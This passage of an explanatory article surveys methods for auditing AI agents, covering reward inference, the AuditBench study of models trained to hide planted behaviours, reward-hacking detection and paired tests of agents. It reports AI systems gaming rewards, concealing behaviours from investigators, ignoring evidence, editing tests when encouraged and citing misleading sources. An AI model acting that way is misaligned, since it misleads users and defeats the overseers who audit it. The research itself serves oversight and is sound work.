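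Telling the AI more about the change restores some information. In another version of the example, the hospital has older patients, 90% of whom have a blood pressure of 1, compared with 40% in training. If the AI knows the 90% figure, then for patients with a blood pressure of 1, the lower bound in favour of B is about −0.55, but the lower bound in favour of A is still −1. This suggests that auditors should tell an agent as precisely as possible what has changed, since a vague warning that "conditions may differ" could make its behaviour harder to predict.

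### Perceived fairness and harm

Bellot and colleagues also ask whether an AI's behaviour reveals how fair it believes its decisions are. They count a decision as fair to someone if the AI expects that the person would have done equally well had they belonged to another group.

Suppose 70% of the patients in one group recover after a certain treatment. The AI might believe that anywhere from none to all of them would have recovered had they belonged to the other group. That rate minus the actual rate is then between −0.7 and 0.3. The range always has a width of 1 and includes zero, because nobody can observe the same person as a member of both groups. An observer can therefore never tell from behaviour whether an AI considers its decision unfair or approximately fair.

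Behaviour reveals a little more about perceived harm. Here, a decision harms a patient if they would have recovered with the other treatment but do not recover with this one. A cures 40% of patients and B fails to cure 40%, and these could be entirely different people or the same ones. The average recovery rates alone therefore imply that the share of patients a grounded AI believes B harms, compared with A, is between 0% and 40%. In the table, the true figure is 20%, because only type 3 patients need A to recover.

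These results concern what the AI believes about individual patients. An auditor who wants to know whether recovery rates actually differ between groups can measure those rates directly.

### If the agent pursues a proxy

So far, the observer has known what the AI is trying to maximise. But training may have given the AI a *proxy*, a goal that is usually achieved along with the intended one. The medical AI might maximise its own measure of patient health, which does not always match actual recovery.

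Suppose the observer knows that when a patient with a blood pressure of 1 recovers, the AI's proxy also counts this as a success at least 90% of the time. The lower bounds on the preference gaps fall from −0.4 to −0.64 for B and from −0.8 to −0.82 for A. Of the 0.24 fall for B, only 0.04 comes from recoveries that the proxy may not count. The other 0.2 comes from patients who did not recover with A, who are no longer evidence for B because the proxy may count them as successes. The bound for A falls by only 0.02 because B had no failures among patients whose blood pressure was already 1, so there was no similar evidence for A to begin with.

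If the observer knows nothing about how the proxy relates to recovery, both bounds fall to −1 and the data are useless for predicting the AI's choice. The observer needs reliable knowledge of how the proxy behaves in training, which the AI's actions alone may not provide, since very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. The observer does not need to know how the proxy will behave in the new environment, because the bounds already allow for every possibility there.

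### Testing the assumptions behind the bounds

Grounding is a demanding assumption because it requires the AI's beliefs to be correct for every decision, including those it never makes. The stuck agent in the main example doesn't meet this requirement, because its model is right about its usual policy but wrong about what would happen if it did nothing. Bellot and colleagues suggest that grounding may be reasonable for an AI trained by reinforcement learning in the environment, but an agent that stops exploring too early can end up with similar false beliefs.

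They also consider an AI whose beliefs are only approximately correct. When each probability can be wrong by up to 0.1, they estimate by random sampling that the lower bounds in the medical example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. The exact values are slightly lower, −0.6 and −0.9. Each bound is the sum of two probabilities minus 1, and errors of 0.1 can reduce both probabilities in the first case but only one in the second, where the other is already zero. Small errors in the AI's beliefs therefore widen the range only moderately. If the AI also ignores differences in utility up to some threshold, the observer can rule out a decision only when another is better by more than that threshold.

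An auditor who can set the agent's goals could test grounding directly. If the agent's choices are consistent with its model, the auditor could use bets like those with the lamps to find out what it predicts for decisions it rarely makes. The auditor could then have someone carry out those decisions a few times and compare the results with the predictions.

The observer's data must also include every decision, and each decision must have a positive probability in every situation. If the medical AI had always prescribed B, the observer would have no data on A. As far as the observer could tell, A might cure anywhere from none to all of the patients taking the second drug, so B's advantage could be anywhere from −0.6 to 1. Logs from training may supply the missing data if the AI explored then, but later logs probably will not. The observer also needs a record of all the AI's inputs, because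 a hidden cause could otherwise distort the apparent effects of its decisions.

Finally, the bounds assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback. The medical AI makes one decision per patient, and the outcome does not affect its later inputs. Bellot and colleagues warn that their bounds may be unreliable where feedback matters, as it does for most agents that act repeatedly on the same system. The method of Richens and colleagues allows each action to affect later states, but it requires an agent that accepts the auditor's goals.

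## How well do these methods work on language models?

A language model writes text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. To infer the model's reward, an auditor must first decide what counts as a state and an action. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) define the state as the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action as the next token. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) instead treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action.

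The auditor knows the dynamics whether an action is a single token or a whole response. Each token is added to the text before it, and a whole response has no next state. The shaping ambiguity remains when actions are tokens. According to *Beyond Imitation* (2025), the log-probability that a fine-tuned model gives a token is the token's task reward plus a shaping term.

Auditors can also try any prompt and sample many responses to it, which gives them more variation than the log in the main example. These advantages shrink when a model works as an agent, because what it writes then affects the files, websites and users it deals with. The attempts to recover a training reward described below all use single responses, and their models have at most 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), which is small by current standards.

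### Comparing a model before and after training

Developers first train a language model to predict large amounts of text. Many then use *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, in which people compare pairs of responses and a separate reward model learns to predict their preferences. Further training pushes the language model towards responses that get high scores from the reward model, while a penalty with weight β keeps it close to its earlier version.

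A language model writes much of its text only because that text is ordinary English, so the earlier version provides a useful baseline. If the further training reaches its optimum, the probability of response y to prompt x is

π₁(y|x) = π₀(y|x) exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where π₀ is the model before this training, π₁ is the model after it, R is the reward, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging gives

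R(x, y) = β log(π₁(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

Suppose a model used to answer complaints with an apology 20% of the time and a blunt explanation 80% of the time, and after training does each half the time. The odds of an apology have risen from 1:4 to 1:1, so the training reward for an apology must have been higher than the reward for a blunt explanation by β ln 4, or about 1.4β, even though the finished model seems indifferent between them.

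This comparison shows only what the training changed. If both versions flatter users equally often, the ratio is 1 and the comparison doesn't detect the flattery. An auditor can also calculate the ratio for any two models, even if the second learned by imitating examples, so finding a reward that fits the change is not evidence that the developers used it. Researchers can test whether a method recovers the training reward only if they already know that reward.

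### Reconstructing a toxicity reward

Joselowitz and colleagues ran an early test of this kind on two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained the models to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier's score as the reward. They then fitted a new reward, a weighted sum of the numbers that represent a text inside the original model. They chose the weights so that non-toxic responses from the trained model scored higher than toxic ones from the untrained model.

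When used to classify 500 held-out sentences as toxic or non-toxic, the recovered reward was right 84% of the time for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. These figures measure agreement with the sentences' toxicity labels, not with the training reward. The recovered rewards scored slightly better than the classifier they were meant to reconstruct, whereas a faithful copy would have repeated the classifier's mistakes. The researchers had also sorted the examples into toxic and non-toxic before fitting, which an auditor could do only if they already knew what the training was for.

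The fit was also ambiguous. Joselowitz and colleagues kept the reward from each of 60 passes through the data. Eight of these rewards were similarly accurate, but some heavily penalised toxic sentences while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. The researchers consider this a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits the task. It is a problem for an auditor, because even rewards from a single fitting run imply different things about what the model is avoiding or seeking.

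They also used the recovered rewards to train the original models again. The table gives the resulting toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a standard benchmark. The "poor" rewards came from models whose original training had gone badly.

| Reward used in training | 70 million parameters | 410 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.4% | 23.7% |
| Original reward | 6.7% | 22.2% |
| Good recovered reward | 6.2% | 22.3% |
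| Poor recovered reward | 16.5% | 23.6% |

In the smaller model, the good recovered reward worked about as well as the original, and the poor one left the model more toxic than it was without training. The result for the larger model is not very informative, because even the original reward hardly reduced its toxicity. Overall, the method produced a usable substitute for the reward on a task the researchers had specified.

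### Larger models and a range of rewards

Bou and colleagues, from the same group, tested models of up to 8 billion parameters. They estimated a probability distribution over possible rewards rather than a single reward, and updated it in five rounds, each with a fifth of the data. They also tested a second task, helpfulness, where model size made almost no difference. The recovered reward scored the trained model's response higher in 72.5% of pairs with a 1-billion-parameter model and 72.9% with an 8-billion-parameter model.

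A model trained on the reward from the first round scored well without doing the task. Its responses drifted off topic, repeated themselves and broke off, which avoided toxic words. Training on the rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025), which concentrates on pairs where the fitted reward is wrong or uncertain, also reports a reduction close to that from the true reward. A reward can therefore fit the observed responses fairly well and still be a bad target for training, because training produces responses unlike those in the data.

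Bou and colleagues measure identifiability by how much the distribution narrows from round to round, but their approximation treats the weights in the reward as independent. Suppose two features of a text always rise and fall together. The data then determine only the sum of their weights, just as the log in the main example determines only a − 0.7b. More data should not reduce the uncertainty about how that sum divides between them, but the approximate uncertainty about each weight shrinks anyway. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence that the data identify the reward.

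### Recognising the trained model's responses

In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) recover a reward using only samples from the two models. For each prompt, they mix one response from the trained model with four from the baseline. They then train a network to pick out the trained model's response, and use the score it gives each response as the recovered reward.

The method assumes the formula above for π₁. If response i came from the trained model and the others from the baseline, the probability of drawing this set of responses is

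π₁(yᵢ) × (product of π₀ over the other responses) = exp(R(yᵢ)/β) / Z × (product of π₀ over all the responses).

Both Z and the last product are the same whichever response came from the trained model, so they cancel when the network compares the possibilities. The probability that it was response i is therefore

exp(R(yᵢ)/β) / Σⱼ exp(R(yⱼ)/β).

This matters because nobody can calculate Z, which is a sum over every possible response. In the earlier example, if one model gives an apology and the other a blunt explanation, the odds that the apology came from the trained model are 0.5 × 0.8 to 0.5 × 0.2, or 4 to 1. The logarithm of 4 is again 1.4.

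The auditor can't work out the scale of the reward from the samples without knowing β. Each prompt also has its own unknown constant, so the auditor can't tell whether the model gets more reward for discussing cooking or war. These constants don't matter while other people choose the prompts, but they could matter if an agent can steer a conversation from one subject to another.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the results it is the maximum.) Increasing the data from 5,000 sets of responses to 50,000 raised the correlation from 0.79 to 0.89, and doubling the data to 100,000 sets made no further difference. These correlations are much better evidence of recovering a training reward than the toxicity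 accuracy, because they compare the two rewards directly.

The researchers then trained the baseline model on the recovered reward, which tests the reward on responses that neither original model wrote. Another language model judged the results and preferred the new model's responses to the original trained model's between 46% and 49% of the time, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. In a comparison of methods, the new model made up 94% of the difference in true reward between the baseline and the original trained model. A method that copies the trained model without producing a separate reward made up 99%. Retraining can therefore show that a recovered reward reproduces the behaviour, but copying the trained model directly can reproduce it too. The test also used the same starting model and training settings as the original, so it does not show whether the reward would work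 for a different model.

The second part of IR³ looks for *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score without improving its work. The researchers trained models on flawed rewards, including one that favoured long responses and one that favoured excessive caution. They used a second network to split the recovered reward into features, then flagged the features that made unusually large contributions on known examples of hacking. For long responses, they found 22 such features, covering elaboration, repetition, needless caveats and padded lists.

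Given one hacked response and one normal one, these features scored the hacked response higher between 86% and 91% of the time. Retraining the over-cautious model to avoid its flagged features reduced refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly. This result is stronger evidence for the description than the features' labels are. But the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the hack, so somebody has to notice the problem before they can use the method to explain it.

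### Measuring honesty against kindness

An auditor can also decide in advance which goals matter and estimate only their weights. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this with a model that psychologists built to explain people's polite speech. In a typical question, someone has baked a cake, the speaker privately gives it one to five stars, and the language model picks what the speaker would say from eight phrases such as "not amazing".

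The fitted model assumes that the speaker chooses phrases with a high total of

(weight × informativeness) + (weight × kindness) + (weight × self-presentation).

Self-presentation means seeming to have a particular balance between informing and pleasing. A number φ describes that balance, from 0 (wanting only to please) to 1 (wanting only to inform). The researchers asked separately what each phrase means for a given number of stars, then estimated φ, the three weights and how consistently the speaker follows the total.

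Commercial models that reasoned briefly before answering had a φ about 0.2 higher than versions that did not. Instructions to be informative or kind also changed the estimates in the expected directions, and by more than they do in people. For people, φ is 0.49 when told to be informative and 0.37 when told to be kind.

On held-out responses, the fitted parameters gave an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for parameters chosen at random. This comparison is weak because it doesn't show whether a model with different goals would predict the responses just as well. Smaller models that the researchers trained themselves provide a more convincing check. Training on data that emphasise truthfulness and following instructions led to a higher weight on informativeness than training on data that emphasise harmlessness. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, and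 differences between the original models persisted to the end.

Murthy and colleagues acknowledge that these three goals may not be the best ones for describing a language model. The method will produce three weights from any set of responses, even if the model that wrote them pursues something else. The weights are useful for comparing models, and are best read as a compact description of how each model handles one kind of social situation, not as the reward it was trained on.

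### How often do investigators find a planted behaviour?

AI developers usually cannot say what a model has learned, so it is hard to check an auditor's answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using models that were deliberately trained to have known behaviours. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or faking solutions to impossible programming problems.

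The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with invented documents describing the behaviour. They then trained the models not to confess, either with examples of answers that don't reveal the behaviour or with a method that also penalises confessions. The investigator, another language model called Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run succeeded if any guess was right.

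The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The table shows the results when it also had one of several tools. In the versions with a helper, another language model wrote a varied set of inputs.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing plain text, with a helper | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side of the conversation, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a response, with a helper | 51.6% |
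| The same three tools without a helper | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's internal activity to promote honesty | 22.3% |

The tool helps by covering situations the investigator is unlikely to try. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic, an AI company. The investigator rarely found this by chatting, because it had no reason to pose as one. When the tool made the model write the user's messages, some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

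The investigator often didn't use the useful evidence available to it. When it had the plain-text tool without a helper, it never used the tool in two thirds of the runs. With one model that faked programming solutions, a tool that reads internal activity found features about competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools.

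The kind of training affected the success rate as much as the tools did. Averaged over all tools, the rate was 51.3% for models trained on documents and discreet answers, but 22.2% for models trained on conversations and penalised for confessing. For this second group, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat, and most lowered it. Tools that examine a model's internals raised the success rate somewhat for the easiest group but lowered it, on average, for both groups penalised for confessing.

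These rates are for short descriptions of behaviour. The conversation-trained models learned by imitation, so their planted behaviours have no training reward to recover. Allowing ten guesses also makes the test easier than a real audit, where the auditor would still have to find out which guess was right. Since all 56 models have a planted behaviour, the rates do not measure how often the investigator would report one in a model that has none.

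### What planted behaviours can show

Planted behaviours are good for comparing tools and exposing failures. If an investigator cannot find a behaviour that a model shows strongly, there is little reason to trust that investigator to find a subtler one. Success is harder to interpret, because researchers choose behaviours they can describe in a sentence and use narrow training to instil them. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that such training may change a small, easily readable part of the network, while natural training may spread a behaviour more widely.

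Researchers need to check that a model reliably shows the behaviour planted in it before treating that behaviour as the correct answer. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models showed their stated behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen3-14B. Only seven met both criteria. An investigator who finds nothing in one of the other six may be describing that model accurately.

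*The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the way a quirk is trained into a model affects how easily it can be found. The researchers used seven training methods to give small models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often. Tools that read the models' internals still found the quirks much more easily after some methods than others. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers worked them into the data from the model's original preference training, which was the most realistic method, or planted them by having one model imitate another.

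Planting can also damage a model in ways that affect the audit. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases about patients' race, sex or age. An internal tool uncovered more about the racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but less about the sex bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the damage by assuming that it always makes a behaviour easier to find, or always harder.

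*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compares new behaviours more directly with those a model already had. The researchers use many models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on, called an introspection adapter, that makes a model describe its own behaviours. On AuditBench, an investigator with this tool succeeded in 59% of runs, about the same as with the best tool in the table. In a separate test of two behaviours, models described them in 22% and 26% of responses when the researchers planted them after training the adapter. The rates fell to 8% and 10% when the behaviours were already in the starting model used to train the adapter. An auditor of a finished commercial model is usually in this harder position, without a clean earlier version for comparison.

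Shenoy and colleagues also examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The planted behaviour is closer to a goal than most, because its 52 habits all serve one purpose. With the add-on, the model's descriptions of itself included 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without it. They never included the aim of getting a high score from a reward model.

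## How should an auditor choose tests for an AI agent?

An AI agent that analyses a dataset and gives the right answer may have worked it out from the data or already known it. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proves that an auditor cannot tell which from the original run alone, because any recorded steps and answer could have come from either of two possible agents that respond differently when someone changes the data.

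The proof constructs two agents that take the same steps to analyse data favouring option A, and both answer A. If the data are edited to favour B, the first agent switches to B and the second still answers A. A grader who sees only the original run gets identical material from both agents and has to give them the same score, however carefully the grader reads the steps.

Two agents can behave the same way on any finite set of tests and still differ on the next one. Auditors therefore have to decide which differences between agents matter to them, and choose tests where those differences would change the agents' behaviour.

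### Changing the evidence

Zhang and Li tested agents on 18 questions about gene activity in single cells. For each question, they chose in advance a simple calculation that gives the answer the data support, such as which type of cell has the highest average activity of a certain gene. They then edited the data in three ways and repeated the calculation to confirm that each edit had worked:

- A neutral edit shuffles the cells and genes and changes some labels, so the agent's answer should stay the same.
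- A withdrawal removes the evidence, for example by deleting the gene in question, so the agent should change its answer or report that the data cannot decide.
- A reversal makes the data support another option, so the agent should switch to that option.

Agents using three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was reversed, they followed it in 61% of runs and kept their original answer in 30%. Only 41% of runs passed the full test, which requires the agent to answer correctly on the original data, react when the data is withdrawn, and switch its answer when the evidence is reversed. Neutral edits changed the answers no more often than running the same agent twice did, so random variation does not explain these results.

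In one run, the agent noticed that the gene PECAM1 was missing from the file and answered PECAM1 anyway because it was "the only option left". The benchmark marked the answer correct.

The agents also ranked differently on the full test than on the original questions. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every original question correctly but passed the full test only 31% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 87% of the original questions correctly and passed the full test 56% of the time. Part of Haiku's lead on the full test came from cases where it changed its answer after evidence was withdrawn but didn't report that the evidence was missing.

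Keeping the original answer is not always a fault, since a scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology. But most runs that kept it never mentioned a conflict. Zhang and Li also replaced the gene names in ten tasks with meaningless codes. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, while accuracy with data barely changed. The agents followed reversed evidence in 93% of runs, up from 58%. They could evidently analyse the data, but what they already knew seems to have made them less likely to follow it.

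An auditor who edits the evidence must also change the answer key to match. When Zhang and Li kept the original key, a run that followed the reversed data scored lower than one that ignored it in almost nine out of ten cases. A language model that judged the agents' steps against the same key did no better.

### What to hold fixed

The versions in a paired test should differ only in the thing being tested. During development, one of Zhang and Li's agents discovered an edit because a file name had been left inside a compressed file. Zhang and Li then passed every file, including the originals, through the same program to remove such clues.

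An auditor who adds information also needs a control, because any extra document may change what an agent does. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, gave agents questions that require combining facts from Wikipedia. Each agent answered every question once with the usual material, once with an added source containing the correct answer, and once with a matching source containing a wrong answer.

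| Model | Usual material | Correct answer added | Wrong answer added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 53.0% | 70.9% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 14B | 67.0% | 83.9% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.0% | 83.3% | 64.3% |

The last two columns differ by 19 to 26 percentage points, so success depended on the supplied answer and not just on the presence of another source. But this difference combines the help from a correct answer with the harm from a wrong one. Supplying the answer also hid a difference in ability by eliminating the larger Qwen model's 5.0-point lead.

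Luo and Peng also tried to detect from the record of each run whether the agent had used a supplied answer. Their detector looked for a single source that covered both the question and the agent's answer. It worked well when one source was enough, but failed when they split the answer between two sources. The paired test still found differences of 12 and 15 points in the two models they tried.

An auditor can use the same approach to test one part of an agent's software. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) had six language models answer questions about the 2026 US midterm elections and varied their stored memories about a user. Each question had ten fixed search results, one of which contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. Hagar ran 3,000 trials, and each trial with a memory had a matching trial without one.

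A memory that the user liked a particular publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect. When the memory described a user who distrusted the mainstream media and had a theory about the election's integrity, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a misleading article in 54% of answers, up from 24%, while the three OpenAI models never cited it. An auditor who tested only one of these models could have reached the wrong conclusion about the others.

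These results apply to the models running in Hagar's open-source software. Commercial products have different instructions, tools and memory systems, and an outside auditor usually cannot change those one at a time.

### Rewriting the agent's past

Some agents keep a record of what they have tried and how well it worked. *REPLAYLENS* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests which features of this record an agent uses by editing the record and having the agent make its next decision again. For example, if the record gives strategy A a score of 0.9 and strategy B 0.1, the auditor can swap the scores, move each complete entry to a different position, or rename the strategies in both the record and the list of options. An agent that chooses by score should switch strategies only after the swap.

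Xu and colleagues also give an example of Zhang and Li's argument. They trained two kinds of small program to summarise past results. The two kinds made the same choices as each other, both with the original records and with no records. When the researchers moved whole entries, one kind's choices never changed, while the other's changed between 54% and 80% of the time, depending on the training run.

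OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra responded to the scores. After a correction for random variation, swapping them changed 81% of its choices, and moving complete entries changed none.

The researchers then gave Astra eight past results and let it run three new experiments before submitting a machine-learning model. Swapping the past scores reduced the final result from 0.618 to 0.359, so the new experiments did not make up for the false scores. A random search given the same records also fell, from 0.610 to 0.443, so the false records account for part of Astra's drop.

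In 24 debugging tasks, swapping the scores of earlier patches changed 60% of Astra's first choices but only 17% of its final submissions. Its average score on hidden tests fell from 1.0 to 0.875. A test that measured only the first choice would have overstated the effect on the final submissions.

### Sending probes where the logs are thin

An auditor may only want to know how well a new policy, the *target policy*, will perform, using logs from an older one. In *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents*, Li, Bi and Ding (2026) combine such logs with a limited number of trial runs, which they call probes.

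Suppose a delivery robot can take either the stairs or a ramp. The target policy takes the stairs on 20% of deliveries, but the old policy did so on only 1%. To estimate the target policy's performance, the auditor weights each recorded result by how often the target policy takes that route, divided by how often the route appears in the data. Each delivery by stairs then counts 20 times and each delivery by ramp about 0.81 times, so the estimate is very sensitive to the few deliveries by stairs.

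The *mismatch score* measures this problem. For each case, the auditor squares the target frequency and divides it by the frequency in the data, then adds up the results:

0.2²/0.01 + 0.8²/0.99 ≈ 4.65.

The lowest score is 1, when the frequencies match. The score is infinite if the target policy visits a case that never appears in the data. When the auditor can estimate the frequencies accurately enough, the upper limit on the mean squared error is proportional to the score divided by the number of runs. The auditor would therefore need about 4.65 times as many runs from the old logs as from matching data to get the same limit.

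If probes make up 20% of the combined data and 96% of them use the stairs, the overall share of deliveries by stairs is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.96 = 0.2. This matches the target, so the score falls to 1. If the auditor had run the target policy in those probes instead, the share would be 4.8% and the score about 1.51. The best probes therefore differ from the target policy, because they compensate for what the logs lack.

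The many deliveries by ramp in the old logs limit how much probes can lower the score. If probes make up only 10% of the data, the score cannot fall below about 1.09, even if the agent takes the stairs in every probe.

The environment's dynamics set another limit. If only 30% of buildings have stairs, no probe policy can use them more often than that. With probes making up 20% of the data, the lowest possible score is then about 1.27. In general, an agent's visits to a state must equal the runs that start there plus the arrivals from other states, with later visits counting less. Every pattern of visits that obeys this rule comes from some policy, so the auditor can find the pattern with the lowest score and then calculate the policy that produces it.

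The auditor rarely knows these frequencies in advance. Li and colleagues estimate the dynamics from the logs, predict where the target policy would go, run some probes and update their estimates. They repeat this for three rounds and compare the results with those from three simpler methods. The table gives the typical error in the estimated performance:

| Setting | Logs only | Random probes | Running the target policy | Designed probes |
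|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld, 100 logs, 5 probes | 2.97 | 2.91 | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| Gridworld, 100 logs, 200 probes | 2.97 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| LunarLander, 1,000 logs, 20 probes | 11.0 | 11.6 | 9.5 | 5.7 |
| Driving, 1,000 logs, 50 probes | 0.038 | 0.031 | 0.023 | 0.011 |
| Driving, 500 logs, 100 probes | 0.040 | 0.029 | 0.016 | 0.017 |

The true performance is about 3.0 in Gridworld, a small maze, and about 14 in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing. The driving test starts from records of human drivers and evaluates a trained driving policy in a simulator. In Gridworld, five designed probes gave a smaller error than 200 random ones. But with 200 probes, running the target policy worked almost as well as designing them, and it did slightly better in the last driving test, by a difference within the margin of error. Designing the probes therefore matters most when the auditor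 can run only a few.

This method estimates how well the policy performs but doesn't show why, and it gives no information about the policy's reward or beliefs. The auditor must already know the target policy's action probabilities. The mismatch score requires coverage of the cases the policy visits, which differs from persistent excitation, a condition on whether the data identify the environment. The score also ignores how much harm each case could cause, so the auditor may run few probes for a rare disaster. Li and colleagues leave estimating the worst outcomes to future work.

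### Randomising within a run

An auditor may also want to know when it is worth stepping in. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer-support agent that looks up accounts and changes orders. Each time the agent proposed an action, the software either executed it directly or sent it to a stronger model for review, with equal probability. The reviewer could approve the action, replace it or ask the customer for more information. The agent then continued, so a single run could contain many random choices.

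The software chose which actions to review at random, so hidden common causes cannot bias a comparison between reviewed and unreviewed actions. The comparison identifies the effect of a review on the final outcome when the software keeps reviewing later actions at random. The auditor doesn't need to see inside the agent or know how the environment works.

The effect of reviewing an action depends on what happens later in the run. Suppose an agent makes a mistake that a review of either of its next two actions would catch, and the task fails if nobody catches it. Reviewing the first action raises the success rate from 50% to 100% if the second is reviewed half the time, and from 0% to 100% if the second is never reviewed. Reviewing either action alone adds 100 points, but so does reviewing both, so adding the two separate effects would count the same benefit twice. In a real run, an early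 review can also change which actions the agent proposes later.

Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate three effects: reviewing one action when later reviews are random, reviewing one action when there are no later reviews, and reviewing every action of a certain kind compared with never reviewing. Randomisation identifies all three in principle, but few runs provide direct evidence about the last two. If ten actions remain, only about one run in 1,024 will have no further reviews. They fill this gap with a statistical model, so their estimates can be wrong if the model's assumptions about the effects are wrong.

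Researchers checked the model on nine rules, such as reviewing every action that looks up an order. They ran each rule 456 times and compared the results with the model's predictions from 2,280 randomised runs. All nine rules improved the success rate in both the direct tests and the predictions, and the two margins of error overlapped for every rule.

Averages sometimes hid useful differences. On a simulated phone, reviewing actions that involved time and calculations raised the average score by 1.8 points (95% confidence interval −0.2 to 3.8). For actions that constructed a timestamp, the gain was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 12.6). However, Sawarni and colleagues examined 49 groups of actions without adjusting the intervals for multiple comparisons, so some apparent effects may be due to chance.

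In another experiment, a coding agent worked on problems, some with contradictory tests. After each failed attempt, it received at random either a neutral note or encouragement to break the rules by editing the tests. The encouragement increased violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and 9.4 points after the fifth. The confidence intervals overlap, but the pattern suggests that auditors should test agents late in a difficult task as well as at the start.

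All of these experiments used relatively small models. The benefit of a review also depends on the reviewer, so an auditor who uses a different reviewer would have to measure the benefit again.

### Varying commands to a trained robot

*When Is a Learned Command Adapter Worth It?* (Li, 2026) studies simulated walking robots whose policies no longer change. An outside program tells each robot how fast to move and turn, and the policy controls its joints. Li replaced the usual commands with random ones from the whole permitted range, then fitted a model that predicts the robot's movement, height and effort.

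For a four-legged robot, the model explained 94% of the variation in sideways movement. Li kept the stumbles and slips in the data. A model fitted only to selected, high-quality movements did much worse, scoring −1.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect and always guessing the average scores 0.

This model describes the policy and the robot's body together, just as b/(1 + bk) combined the policy and the environment in the settled example. It can predict how the current robot responds to a command, but its predictions may fail if a developer replaces the policy.

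Li then asked whether a program could reduce the robot's mechanical work by choosing a different command in each situation. In each of 480 states, Li tried three commands (full speed, 90% and 75%), resetting the simulated robot to exactly the same state before each one. Choosing the best command in each state would have reduced the work by 5.2%.

A program that learned to choose among the commands reduced work by 0.68%. Part of this saving came from using slower commands more often, whatever the situation. Choosing commands at random with the same frequencies saved 0.13%, so only about 0.55% came from matching the command to the situation. The typical error in the predicted differences in work was 11.6%, more than twice the largest possible saving. A model can therefore predict movement well and still be too inaccurate to choose between commands.

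A larger experiment used a rule to decide whether to recommend the program. The rule recommended it only if the data clearly showed that it saved more than 1% over both the best fixed command and the matching random mixture, and violated the success and time limits in at most 5% of cases. The rule rejected the program if the data clearly showed that it failed one of these requirements. Otherwise, the result was inconclusive. Across four sets of simulated situations, the rule rejected the program twice and was inconclusive twice. It did recommend the program in an artificial test with a large built-in benefit, which showed that a positive verdict was possible. An auditor of AI agents could use a similar rule to avoid treating an inconclusive test as evidence of safety.

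### Matching the test to the question

The designs differ mainly in what the auditor has to control and what the results identify:

| Test | Access needed | Main cost or risk | What it identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the evidence (Zhang and Li; Luo and Peng) | The agent's files or sources | Designing and checking each edit | Whether the policy responds to that evidence |
| Changing one component (Hagar) | The agent's instructions, tools and memories | Many repeated runs | The component's effect on behaviour |
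| Replaying an edited history (Xu and colleagues) | The agent's stored records | Low in a copy of the system, but false records could harm live work | Which features of the record the policy uses |
| Designing probes (Li and colleagues) | Old logs, the target policy's action probabilities and permission to run other policies | Visits to unfamiliar and possibly dangerous states | The target policy's average performance |
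| Randomising interventions (Sawarni and colleagues) | The ability to interrupt a run | Thousands of runs, and harm from some interventions | The intervention's effect on the outcome |
| Varying commands (Li) | The commands, and exact resets for comparing choices | Falls, if the robot is real | The combined response of the policy and the robot |

In the main example, the auditor wants to know whether it is safe to switch off an agent that follows u = −0.7x. Feeding the agent edited readings of x would only identify its policy, which the auditor can already get from the log. Running the same policy again would leave a and b undetermined.

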